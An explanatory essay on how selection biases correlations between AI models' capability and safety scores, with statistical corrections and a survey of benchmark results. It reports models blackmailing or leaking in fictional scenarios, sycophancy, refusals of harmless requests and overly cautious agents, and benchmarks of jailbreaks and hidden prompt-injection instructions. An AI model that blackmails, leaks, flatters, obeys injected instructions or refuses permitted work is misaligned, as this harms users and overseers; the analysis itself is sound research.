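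Leaderboard voters may unintentionally penalise safety when a model refuses a request. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a classifier to identify different kinds of refusal in nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons (many were ties), refusals because the model lacked the ability or information to answer won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons against ordinary answers.

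This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the refusal from the effects of the prompt and the model. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, came closer by using the randomness in models' answers: the same model sometimes refuses a request but answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer, adjusting for the content and riskiness of their prompts.

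The data allowed precise estimates in 13 cases, each pairing one model with one collection of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six cases showed no clear effect. Users evidently don't respond to refusals the same way in every case, and the models in these conversations are much older than those on sale today.

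On a voting leaderboard, a model that refuses often would need better answers elsewhere to reach the top. Answer quality and refusals would then be more positively correlated among the top models than in the whole pool. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) found in Arena's data that commercial models gave better answers than open-source ones and also refused more. This is consistent with selection, but commercial companies may simply have better models and stricter policies.

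The refusal penalty's effect on the relation between capability and a safety score depends on which refusals voters punish. Pasch found a smaller penalty for refusing highly sensitive prompts, such as those involving something illegal. If voters mainly punish models for refusing harmless requests, a safety score based on clearly harmful ones may have little influence on the ranking. Refusals may also be too rare to affect the ranking much. If the penalty on safety has a tenth of the weight of capability, and the two traits are unrelated across all models, they correlate at only +0.20 among the top tenth.

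### Which rule do release decisions follow?

Developers' recent accounts of their release decisions sound more like a minimum standard than a weighted sum. According to more than two dozen sources in Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Under a weighted sum, the models' capability could have made up for their poor safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

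Releasing every model that passes a fixed safety minimum and a fixed capability minimum won't create a trade-off, but it can hide much of a real one. Suppose that capability and safety correlate at −0.50 among all the models a company builds, and it releases only those with above-average safety. Among the released models, the correlation is −0.33. Outsiders would see a weaker trade-off than the company's staff do, because the capable but unsafe models were not released.

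A company may also require more capable models to be safer, since they can do more damage. This resembles selecting on safety minus capability, which creates a positive correlation between the two. If capability and safety are unrelated in the pool and a company releases the half of its models whose safety most exceeds their capability, both measured in standard deviations, the correlation among the released models is +0.47. The most capable released models would look safest because they had to meet a stricter safety standard.

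Commercial pressure could have the opposite effect. Some employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profits over safety. If a company accepted more risk in return for a more capable model, capability would make up for poor safety, and the released models could show a false trade-off between the two.

Mills' report doesn't show which of these rules the companies follow, because it relies largely on unnamed sources and staff were still debating whether to release future models publicly or keep them for internal use. But it is a reason to doubt that developers release models on capability alone, so the correlation among released models could be higher or lower than in the pool.

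Buyers seem more likely to use a composite score, since comparing vendors often means weighing several scores. A buyer who includes safety in a weighted total will tend to find a trade-off between safety and the other scores among the shortlisted models, even if every developer used a separate minimum for each score.

### Models chosen because they attract attention

Researchers and journalists may also choose to study a model because it tops a leaderboard or because it has done something alarming. Suppose a tenth of 1,000 models are exceptionally capable and a tenth are conspicuously unsafe, with no relation between the two. Ten models are both, 90 are only capable, 90 are only unsafe, and 810 are neither.

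Suppose researchers study a panel of all 190 models in the first three groups. Only 10% of the exceptionally capable models on the panel are conspicuously unsafe, but all of the other models are, because they were included for being unsafe. Capability therefore appears to protect against unsafe behaviour. With normally distributed scores and the same cutoffs, the correlation between capability and safety on the panel is +0.62.

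The direction of the bias depends on what attracts researchers' attention. If they study models that are either exceptionally capable or exceptionally safe, the correlation is −0.62. If they study only models that are both capable and unsafe, there is no bias, as when each trait has a separate minimum. We therefore need to know why each model was included in a panel before interpreting a correlation across it.

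### A negative correlation among 188 models

The best-documented reversal of this kind involves two capability benchmarks rather than a safety score. Sha and Zhao found that MATH and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) correlate at about +0.5 across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard but at −0.64 among 188 of its models (95% interval −0.71 to −0.54). Chance is an unlikely explanation for the negative correlation. Across the full leaderboard, all 15 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated.

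The subset consists of all the models with public scores on each benchmark's subtasks. As far as Sha and Zhao describe, nobody chose these models for their results on MATH and MuSR, but the subset has a surplus of well-known models. A model might become well known because it does well overall or because it is outstanding at one thing, and either could produce Berkson's paradox.

If the 188 were the models with the highest sum of MATH and MuSR scores out of all 4,576, then by the selection formula the correlation between the two scores would fall from +0.5 to about −0.44. This sum is the composite that would lower the correlation most. Selection would have to keep only about nine models, or one in 500, to reach −0.64. If the 188 were instead the models with an outstanding score on either benchmark, the correlation would be about −0.47. Fame surely depends on much besides these two scores,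 so the real effect was probably weaker.

Another pair of benchmarks also suggests that the subset was not selected on overall performance. BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlate at 0.96 in both the full leaderboard and the subset. If the 188 models in the subset were the top models by average score, and each benchmark correlated with that average at 0.9, the correlation between the two would fall to about 0.87 in the subset, according to the formula.

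The negative correlation persists among models of similar size, so differences in size, Sha and Zhao's main explanation, can't explain it. The subset is unusual in size, since 161 of its 188 models have 14 billion parameters or more. But the correlation was −0.68 among the 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and −0.30 among the 50 larger ones. In the full leaderboard, the correlation remained positive after controlling for size, at +0.32.

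Five other pairs of benchmarks were negatively correlated in the subset. Controlling for size strengthened four of these correlations, for example from −0.31 to −0.61 for MuSR and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The fifth, between BBH and MATH, nearly disappeared.

Model family is another possible explanation. If one company's models are strong at mathematics and another's at reasoning about stories, a panel that mixes them can show a negative correlation even if the two abilities rise together within each family. In the full leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found a positive correlation between MATH and MuSR in all seven groups they examined, including the Qwen and Llama families. Testing this would require the correlations within each family among the 188 models.

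All six negative correlations pair either MATH or IFEval with one of the other four benchmarks, which suggests that training matters. On this leaderboard, models write out their answers for MATH and IFEval, whereas the other four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Heavily training a model to write out solutions and follow instructions may raise its MATH and IFEval scores without raising the others. A subset that over-represents such models alongside less specialised ones could show all six negative correlations.

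Berkson's paradox may have contributed, but it probably isn't the main cause. Still, the subset shows that the choice of panel can reverse a correlation across thousands of models, even when nobody deliberately selected on the two scores. A small panel can also mislead. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an apparent trade-off between two agent-safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64, disappeared when the panel grew from 7 models to 18.

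## Can the correlation among all models be recovered from the selected ones?

Psychologists reverse the selection formula to estimate a correlation among all job applicants from data on the people an employer hired. The same method could estimate a correlation among all candidate AI models from the selected ones. But it requires knowing which score the selection was based on and how widely that score varied among all the candidates, and outsiders seldom know either for AI models.

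The formulas have case numbers that go back to a 1949 textbook by the psychologist Robert Thorndike. Case II applies to selection on one of the two variables being correlated, Case III to selection on a measured third variable, and Case IV, a later addition, to selection on an unmeasured variable.

### Case II: selection on capability itself

Suppose 300 models have capability scores, but a research group can only afford to run its safety test on the 30 most capable. Among those 30, capability and safety correlate at 0.37. The standard deviation of capability is 15 points across all 300 models and 6.2 among the 30. The Case II formula is

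R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)),

where r is the correlation in the selected set and U is the pool's standard deviation of capability divided by the selected set's. Here U is 15/6.2, or 2.42, and the estimate for all 300 models is 0.69.

This correction reverses the selection formula for capability. It assumes that safety and capability have the same linear relationship in the untested models, with the same scatter around the line. If safety has a standard deviation of 7.7 points among the 30 models, the slope is 0.46 and the scatter is 7.2 points. Across the whole pool, differences in capability would then give safety a standard deviation of 0.46 × 15, or 6.9 points. Including the scatter raises the total to √(6.9² + 7.2²), or about 10. Dividing 6.9 by 10 gives the corrected correlation again, apart from rounding.

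The correction also increases sampling error. With 30 models, the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from 0.01 to 0.64, and the correction formula widens it to 0.03 to 0.90. Brown and colleagues note that a corrected correlation is less biased but has a larger standard error.

In a very small panel, the Case II correction can move the estimate further from the correlation among all models. Among the top three of the invented models A to H, capability and safety correlate at −0.50. Case II changes this to −0.80, but the correlation across all eight models is +0.81. The formula multiplies r by a positive number, so it cannot correct a wrong sign.

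### Case III: selection on a measured third variable

Now suppose the group tested the most popular models instead. If z is popularity, x is capability and y is safety, the formula is

R(xy) = (r(xy) + r(xz)·r(yz)·(U² − 1)) / √((1 + r(xz)²(U² − 1))(1 + r(yz)²(U² − 1))).

U is now the ratio of standard deviations for popularity, and all three correlations come from the selected set. Brown and colleagues give an example in which r(xy) and r(yz) are both 0.30, r(xz) is 0.50 and U is 2, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.50. They warn against using the pool's value of r(xz), even when it is available, because the formula already adjusts for selection. In their example, doing so would raise the corrected correlation to 0.53.

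Case III assumes that selection was based only on z, and that x and y each have a straight-line relation to z with constant scatter. Unlike Case II, it can change a correlation's sign, so it can undo a trade-off that selection created. Sackett and colleagues used this kind of correction for the Belgian students.

When people selected on a third variable, Case II gives the right answer only if that variable is related to safety solely through capability. In the earlier example, where buyers kept the most popular tenth of models, the correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Case III recovers the 0.70, whereas Case II gives 0.74.

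The statistician D. N. Lawley extended Karl Pearson's mathematics to several selection variables in 1943. The Pearson-Lawley correction first estimates, within the selected set, how capability and safety depend on all the selection variables. It then replaces the selected set's variation in those variables with the pool's:

C = c + B(P − p)Bᵀ.

Here c is the table of variances and covariances of capability and safety in the selected set, and C is the same table for the pool. The tables p and P are the corresponding tables for the selection variables, and B contains the slopes. Dividing the covariance in C by the product of the two standard deviations gives the corrected correlation. With one selection variable, the correction reduces to Case III.

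### Case IV: selection on something unmeasured

Employers often rely on impressions that nobody writes down, so there is no z to put into Case III. In *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2006), Le and Schmidt tested a method that needs only the spread of x and the reliability of both scores. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that reflects real differences rather than noise. For models, the steps are as follows.

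1. Divide the selected set's standard deviation of capability scores by the pool's. Call the result u.
2. Estimate how much selection narrowed the models' true capability. If a is the reliability of capability scores in the pool, the ratio for true capability is √((u² − (1 − a)) / a). This is smaller than u because selection leaves the noise unchanged.
3. Calculate the reliability of capability scores in the selected set, which is 1 − (1 − a)/u².
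4. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities in the selected set. This removes the effect of noise.
5. Apply Case II, with U equal to one divided by the ratio from step 2.

For example, suppose u is 0.70, the reliability of capability scores is 0.90 in the pool, the reliability of safety scores is 0.80 in the selected set, and the observed correlation is 0.40. Removing noise raises the correlation to 0.50, and correcting for selection raises it to 0.66. This final figure is the correlation between the models' true levels, so it should be higher than the correlation between their noisy scores, even in the full pool.

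Case IV assumes that whatever drove the selection is related to safety only through true capability. Le and Schmidt deliberately broke this assumption by making the selection variable's correlation with the outcome up to one and a half times what the assumption allows. Their method was still more accurate overall than Case II. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013) counters that nobody can test the assumption, that it may be hard to meet, and that earlier simulations had missed the full extent of the bias. A developer that checks safety before releasing a model breaks the assumption directly. Because the last step of Case IV is the Case II correction, it can't change the correlation's sign either.

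### A test on Scottish schoolchildren

Researchers can rarely check a correction, because they don't know the correlation they are trying to recover. Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, used data that allowed them to check. Of the 75,211 Scottish children born in 1936, 70,805 took the Moray House Test, an intelligence test, on 4 June 1947. A representative group of 1,208, picked by date of birth, also took the Terman-Merrill test, and their teachers rated their personalities.

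Of the 1,208 people, 171 took part in a follow-up study at age 77. They had scored well above average as children. Johnson and colleagues calculated the childhood correlations among these 171 people, corrected them, and compared them with those of the whole group.

| Correlation | The 171 participants | Case II | Maximum likelihood | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moray House and originality | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
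| Moray House and self-confidence | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moray House and height | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Terman-Merrill and originality | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Terman-Merrill and self-confidence | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Terman-Merrill and height | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the population values that make the available data most probable. It assumes that, given the available data, the missing values don't affect who is missing. It did best here, while Case II helped with one test and hardly at all with the other.

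The standard deviation fell from 15.8 to 11.3 on the Moray House Test but only from 20.1 to 19.7 on the Terman-Merrill, although the two tests correlate at 0.80 and the same people dropped out of both. The participants' average on the Terman-Merrill was still 13 points higher than the whole group's. Case II treats an unchanged spread as a sign that no selection took place, so it corrects much less for selection on the Terman-Merrill. Johnson and colleagues attribute this difference to the shapes of the distributions. The Terman-Merrill scores had a slightly longer upper tail and the Moray House scores a slightly longer lower one, though neither departure from a normal curve was large enough to worry most researchers.

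Chance may also have contributed, since a correlation among 171 people has a standard error of about 0.07. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate the two causes.

Case IV looked worst in their comparison, partly because they compared its noise-free estimates with correlations that still contained noise. For the Moray House Test and originality, it estimated a correlation of 0.54. The true value was 0.38, or 0.48 after removing noise with the same assumed reliabilities. Case IV can still be inaccurate after this adjustment. For the Terman-Merrill and originality, it gave 0.37, while the noise-free value is 0.54.

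Johnson and colleagues tested whether such errors are typical, using data from 436 people in a study of separated twins who had taken 42 ability tests. They drew two subsamples that favoured people with higher IQs. About two thirds of the correlations they examined became stronger in the subsamples. After the Case II correction, 68% of the estimates were still more than 10% away from the true value, and 47% were more than 20% away. This standard is harsh for correlations close to zero, where a difference of 0.01 can exceed 10%. But even for the larger correlations between the tests and IQ, the correction barely reduced the average error in the first subsample, from 0.042 to 0.041.

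The subsamples' scores were almost as spread out as the full group's, so the test involved little range restriction to correct. A leaderboard's top tenth is a much narrower group. Johnson and colleagues recommend using both maximum likelihood and Case II, comparing the results, and repeating the analysis after transforming skewed scores. There is good reason to follow this advice when benchmark scores bunch near a ceiling.

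### The dispute over hiring tests

In hiring research, a test's validity is its correlation with job performance. For decades, psychologists relied on a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which corrected validities for range restriction. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that many of these corrections were much too large. The table shows some of the revised estimates, as listed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

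| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Work sample tests | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

A meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century estimated the validity of ability tests to be even lower, at 0.23. The changes matter to employers because removing the ability test from a set of six selection methods lowers the set's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the 2022 figures.

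The 2022 paper disputes only the values that researchers put into the formulas. Some studies test applicants and use the results to decide whom to hire, which can greatly narrow the range of scores. But about 80% of the studies tested current employees, whom the employer had chosen by other means. Researchers often had the applicants' standard deviation only for the first kind of study, and applied the average correction from those studies to both kinds.

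Under the selection formula, if an employer hires the top tenth of applicants by test score alone, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is 41% of that among all applicants. If it hires the top tenth by another method that correlates with the test at 0.5, the figure is 89%. Using the 41% figure to correct a study of the second kind would make the correction far too large.

Oh, Le and Roth replied that range restriction can also be substantial among current employees, for example when the employer selected them with a method very similar to the test. Other critics cited evidence that validities are about the same in both kinds of study, and objected that a lack of information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues answered that they support correction whenever the necessary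 information exists. They accept that strong restriction is possible among current employees but consider it uncommon.

Much of the disagreement is about the ratio of the standard deviation of employees' scores to that of applicants' scores. John Hunter had no standard deviation for applicants in his influential analysis of a US government ability test, so he pooled employees from many jobs as a substitute. Sackett, Berry and colleagues compare several estimates of the ratio in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023). Hunter's was 0.67. A later reanalysis of the studies behind his estimate got 0.77, which becomes 0.86 after adjusting for the smaller variation among applicants for one job than across the whole workforce. A newer set of studies gives about 0.94. Under Case II, these four ratios would correct an observed correlation of 0.25 to 0.36, 0.32,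 0.29 and 0.26, respectively. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, likewise trace overcorrection to the use of national norms instead of recent local applicants.

Sackett and colleagues are right that a ratio from one selection process is weak evidence about the ratio in another, but leaving a correlation uncorrected, as their critics point out, assumes a ratio of 1, which is also an estimate and may be a poor one. The dispute over ability tests continues, and several of the critics defended the tests again in *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

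When good information is lacking, Sackett and colleagues advise reporting the uncorrected correlation and telling the client that it is probably too low. That advice doesn't carry over to AI models, because selection can raise the correlation between capability and safety if voters punish refusals or a company demands more safety from more capable models. The uncorrected figure will then be too high.

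### Do the assumptions hold for AI models?

Every correction formula requires some knowledge of the selection rule, which developers, providers and buyers seldom publish. A researcher who applies Case II to released models assumes that safety, and anything else related to it, affected selection only through capability. If buyers chose models by a composite of capability and safety, the correction would leave most of the bias in the correlation, as it did in Sackett and colleagues' simulation of hiring tests.

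The formulas also need the standard deviation of the whole pool, which includes models that nobody outside the company has seen. In the example of 30 tested models, the pool's standard deviation was 15 points and the corrected correlation was 0.69. If the true standard deviation were 10 points, the corrected correlation would be 0.54, and if it were 20, 0.79. Outsiders can't tell which figure is right from the published models, because those models were selected.

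Models from the same family share training data, methods and often a safety policy, so five of them provide less evidence than five unrelated models. Suppose the 30 models come from six families of five, and that scores within a family correlate at 0.7 for both capability and safety. Together they then provide about as much evidence on whether the two scores are related as ten independent models would. The 95% interval for the corrected correlation widens from [0.03, 0.90] to [−0.66, 0.96]. Researchers can account for this dependence by resampling whole families instead of single models, though six families are too few for a dependable interval.

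A more basic difficulty is that nobody has defined the population of all AI models. An employer has a list of applicants, but for models the equivalent might be one developer's candidates for a release, every public model on a certain date, or every checkpoint ever saved. Open-model sites also host thousands of slightly modified copies, and counting each one would give the most frequently copied models the most weight. Each definition gives its own standard deviation and correlation. The hiring dispute shows how much the choice of reference group matters even when everyone agrees that the population is job applicants.

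Some questions can be answered without the larger population. Schoen's *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions* (2023) calls the use of corrected validities in hiring dubious. According to Sackett and colleagues, Schoen argues partly that range restriction exists in the real world. They reply that an employer needs to know how a test will work among applicants, who haven't been selected yet. A buyer comparing five finalists, by contrast, will choose one of those five, and so doesn't need to know how capability and safety are related among thousands of other models.

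### Heckman's model and bounds

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for cases where unmeasured factors affect both selection and the outcome. It uses two equations. One predicts safety from capability, and the other predicts whether a model gets into the selected set. If the errors in the two equations are correlated, the selected models' average error in safety isn't zero. It is

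ρσ × φ(w)/Φ(w),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors, σ is the standard deviation of the safety error, and w is the model's score in the selection equation. φ(w) is the height of the normal curve at w, and Φ(w) is the probability that a model with that score is selected. The method has two steps:

1. Use all models, selected or not, to estimate w for each one.
2. Among the selected models, predict safety from capability and φ(w)/Φ(w) together. The second term absorbs the effect of selection, so the slope for capability applies to the whole pool.

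Pearson-Lawley requires measuring everything that links selection to safety. Heckman's model doesn't, but it needs data on the rejected AI models and assumes that the errors are normally distributed. In practice it also needs a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on safety. Without one, φ(w)/Φ(w) may be almost a linear function of capability, and the regression can't separate their effects.

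A researcher could use this method to study which public models receive safety tests. Whether a model was available on a particular cloud service might affect its chances of being tested but not its safety. Outsiders can't apply the method to a company's unpublished variants because they have no data for the first step. The company has the data, but it could instead run the safety test on the variants it rejected.

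Bounding the pool's correlation requires less information than estimating one selection rule. The researcher lists the plausible rules and calculates the correlation each would imply. Suppose capability and safety correlate at 0.20 in a selected set that contains the top tenth of a pool. If both scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, the selection formula gives the pool's correlation under each plausible rule.

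| Rule for choosing the top tenth | Correlation in the pool |
|---|---|
| Capability minus safety | −0.60 |
| Capability minus a tenth of safety | 0.00 |
| Capability alone | 0.44 |
| Three times capability plus safety | 0.76 |
| Capability plus safety | 0.80 |

A researcher who knows nothing about the selection rule can't tell from the observed correlation of 0.20 whether the pool's correlation is positive. But if the researcher can rule out a penalty on safety, the pool's correlation must lie between 0.20 (if there was no selection) and 0.80. That range is wide, but every value in it is positive. These bounds don't include sampling error, which would widen them further in a small panel.

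### When to correct and when to bound

A correction is reasonable when the researcher knows which score was used to select the models and has that score for every model in the pool. A group that tests the top 30 models on a public capability leaderboard meets these conditions if it limits its claims to that leaderboard. It should also publish the uncorrected correlation, with intervals for both that account for similarities within model families.

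Bounds are more suitable when the researcher knows roughly what influenced selection but not how much each factor counted. This is usually the case for released models, where capability surely mattered and safety may have. If it is unknown whether safety made selection more or less likely, or which models belong to the pool, the researcher should report the correlation for the selected models and describe how they were selected.

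If the unselected models are available, testing a few of them is better than using any formula. In the example with 300 models, the line fitted to the top 30 predicts the average safety of the other 270 with a standard error of about 6 points, even if the true relationship is linear. Testing 20 of the 270, chosen at random, would estimate the same average with a standard error of about 2 points, and would also show whether the line fits the unselected models.

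## What have comparisons of capability and safety scores across models found?

Published correlations between capability and safety scores range from about +0.8 to −0.9, depending mostly on the safety test. More capable models tend to do well on tests of moral knowledge and truthfulness, and badly on tests that penalise dangerous knowledge. Correlations are weaker for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and they often change when researchers add more models to the comparison.

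Capability and safety scores may be correlated across models because capability affects safety, or because the safety test partly measures capability. The correlation may also come from the set of models compared, if they are too similar in capability, if capability and safety both affected which models were included, if developers differ in ways unrelated to capability, or if there are too few models to rule out chance.

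### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first broad comparison. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They tested 26 open-weight chat models with 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, and 27 base models, which lack training as assistants. They left out most closed models for technical reasons. Their method has four steps:

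1. Test every model on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to one. This sum, called the first principal component, is the capability score.
4. Calculate its Spearman correlation with each safety benchmark, after reversing any benchmark on which a higher score means a less safe model.

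The capability score captured 71% of the chat models' variation on the 12 benchmarks, so a single number summarised their performance fairly well. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
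| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with the capability score almost as strongly as the 12 capability benchmarks that define it, which had an average correlation of 0.83. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability.

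Measures of calibration show how this overlap can arise. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of the quality of such forecasts, adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, accuracy on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with calibration error alone (both reversed so that higher is better). A developer could therefore improve a model's Brier score without making the model any better at judging its own uncertainty.

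The strong negative correlation for WMDP also comes from overlap. WMDP tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security that could help someone build a weapon, and a model gets a higher safety score for answering fewer questions correctly. Models with more general knowledge will usually answer more of these questions correctly, which lowers their safety scores. The result is a good reason to worry about misuse of capable models, but it doesn't show that they are more willing to help an attacker.

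A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer false statements, their users are better off. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve such properties, but they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability won't solve, and that companies shouldn't claim credit for a safety advance when a larger model would have scored higher anyway.

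The results for harmful requests depend on how the models were trained. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks correlated with capability at −0.79 among base models but only −0.31 among chat models. Most base models have little training in refusal, so the more capable ones may be better at producing the harmful answer. Safety training probably weakens the correlation, because two equally capable chat models can have had very different amounts of it. For 26 models, the 95% interval around −0.31 is roughly −0.63 to +0.08, so the remaining correlation could be due to chance.

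Sycophancy is more likely to have a real relation to capability, since the correlation was about −0.67 in chat models and −0.66 in base models. Part of the effect may still be skill, because a model has to infer what the user thinks before it can agree.

The panel's models vary widely in capability, so all the strong correlations are stronger than a buyer would find among similar models. If rank correlations behave like Pearson correlations, the selection formula weakens a correlation of 0.82 to about 0.5 among the most capable tenth of the pool, and one of −0.67 to about −0.35. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and eight of the 26 are from the Qwen1.5 family.

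### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, a 2026 audit by Youting Wang and colleagues, examined four safety benchmarks for agents using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 by nine organisations. Six of the models were from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere. The audit measured capability by averaging standardised scores on 500 MMLU questions and the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

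| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Judge whether 571 records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore an attacker's instructions hidden in the output of its tools (300 cases) | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Avoid carrying out 44 harmful tasks with several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Do office work in a simulated Slack workspace while ignoring hidden instructions (100 cases) | 5 |

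The audit found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm when it compared seven models. Models that were better at recognising safe records as safe tended to be worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a Spearman correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Both benchmarks measure safety, but an apparent trade-off between capability and safety could also disappear when more models are compared.

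A rank correlation of 0.64 across seven models could be due to chance. If the two scores were unrelated, seven models would still show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When the researchers repeatedly drew seven of their 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is also about what chance would produce.

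The audit shows that correlations from small panels are unstable. Even the panel of 18 doesn't settle whether the correlation is positive or negative, since removing one organisation at a time gave values from −0.22 to +0.39. The audit doesn't establish Berkson's paradox, because it contains no evidence that both scores, or something related to them, influenced which seven models the researchers tested first.

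In the audit, the correlation between MMLU scores and specificity on R-Judge (the share of safe records that a model correctly calls safe) also shrank, from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20.

### How the scoring rule changes the answer

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches (recall) with the share of its warnings that are correct (precision):

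F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 score of 0.69. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models, even though those five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability also depends on which score is used. The correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records), and 0.16 for specificity. All three scores were calculated from the same model answers.

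A model can score well on AgentHarm because it is incompetent. The benchmark measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, but one of the lowest GPQA scores. It doesn't seem to understand risk unusually well, since it recognised only 4% of safe records in R-Judge as safe.

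In the audit's published scores for the 18 models, the rank correlation between AgentHarm safety and GPQA is only about +0.1. It rises to nearly +0.5 without Llama-3.1-8B and Claude 3 Haiku, the two models with the highest safety scores. Removing models after seeing their results is itself a kind of selection, so the higher figure isn't a better estimate. But it shows how much the correlation can depend on two weak models, at least one of which may score as safe only because it fails at the tasks.

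InjecAgent's score leaves out replies that its program can't interpret, which introduces selection within each model's results. Llama-3.1-8B gave usable replies in 116 of 300 cases and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would be 12% if every unusable reply counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe. More capable models tended to give more usable replies (correlation 0.55), so the missing cases are not random.

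Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) notes that an overly cautious agent that declines legitimate requests may get a low score for reasons unrelated to data safety. It recommends measuring capability and safety separately.

### Blackmail, leaks and jailbreaks

The audit also compared capability with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. Each model made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini in 1%. Across 21 models, capability and safety in these scenarios correlated at −0.44, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. The 95% interval ran from −0.85 to +0.09.

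The researchers then tested more models in two stages. The correlation was +0.54 among the six models in the first stage and +0.01 among the 13 in the second. Across all 40 models it was −0.16, with an interval from −0.54 to +0.22.

The estimated change in correlation between the two panels was +0.27, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so there may have been no change, and newer models may not have overcome the problem. A different mix of developers doesn't explain the weaker correlation. When the researchers drew 21 models from the larger panel, with the same number from each organisation as in the smaller panel, the median correlation was −0.17.

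The original correlation of −0.44 may also have been too strong because of something like the winner's curse. Researchers are more likely to follow up striking results, and some results are striking partly by luck. The 40 models include the original 21, so any chance error in the first result still affects the pooled estimate. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07.

A contrast between ordinary work and safety in the original panel is better supported. Across the same 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on 40 customer-service tasks but at −0.41 with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. The difference was about 1.0, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Whatever made these models better at ordinary work did not make them equally better at avoiding blackmail and leaks. The researchers didn't repeat the customer-service tasks with the new models,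 so nobody knows whether the contrast would hold in the larger panel.

The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks also rose, from +0.08 across 21 models to +0.34 across 41 (interval +0.03 to +0.60), though the interval for the change again includes zero. Ren and colleagues had found a correlation of −0.31 when they tested older chat models with different jailbreaks. The sign may have changed because developers improved their safety training, but the models and tests differ too much to be sure.

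### Relations within developers and between them

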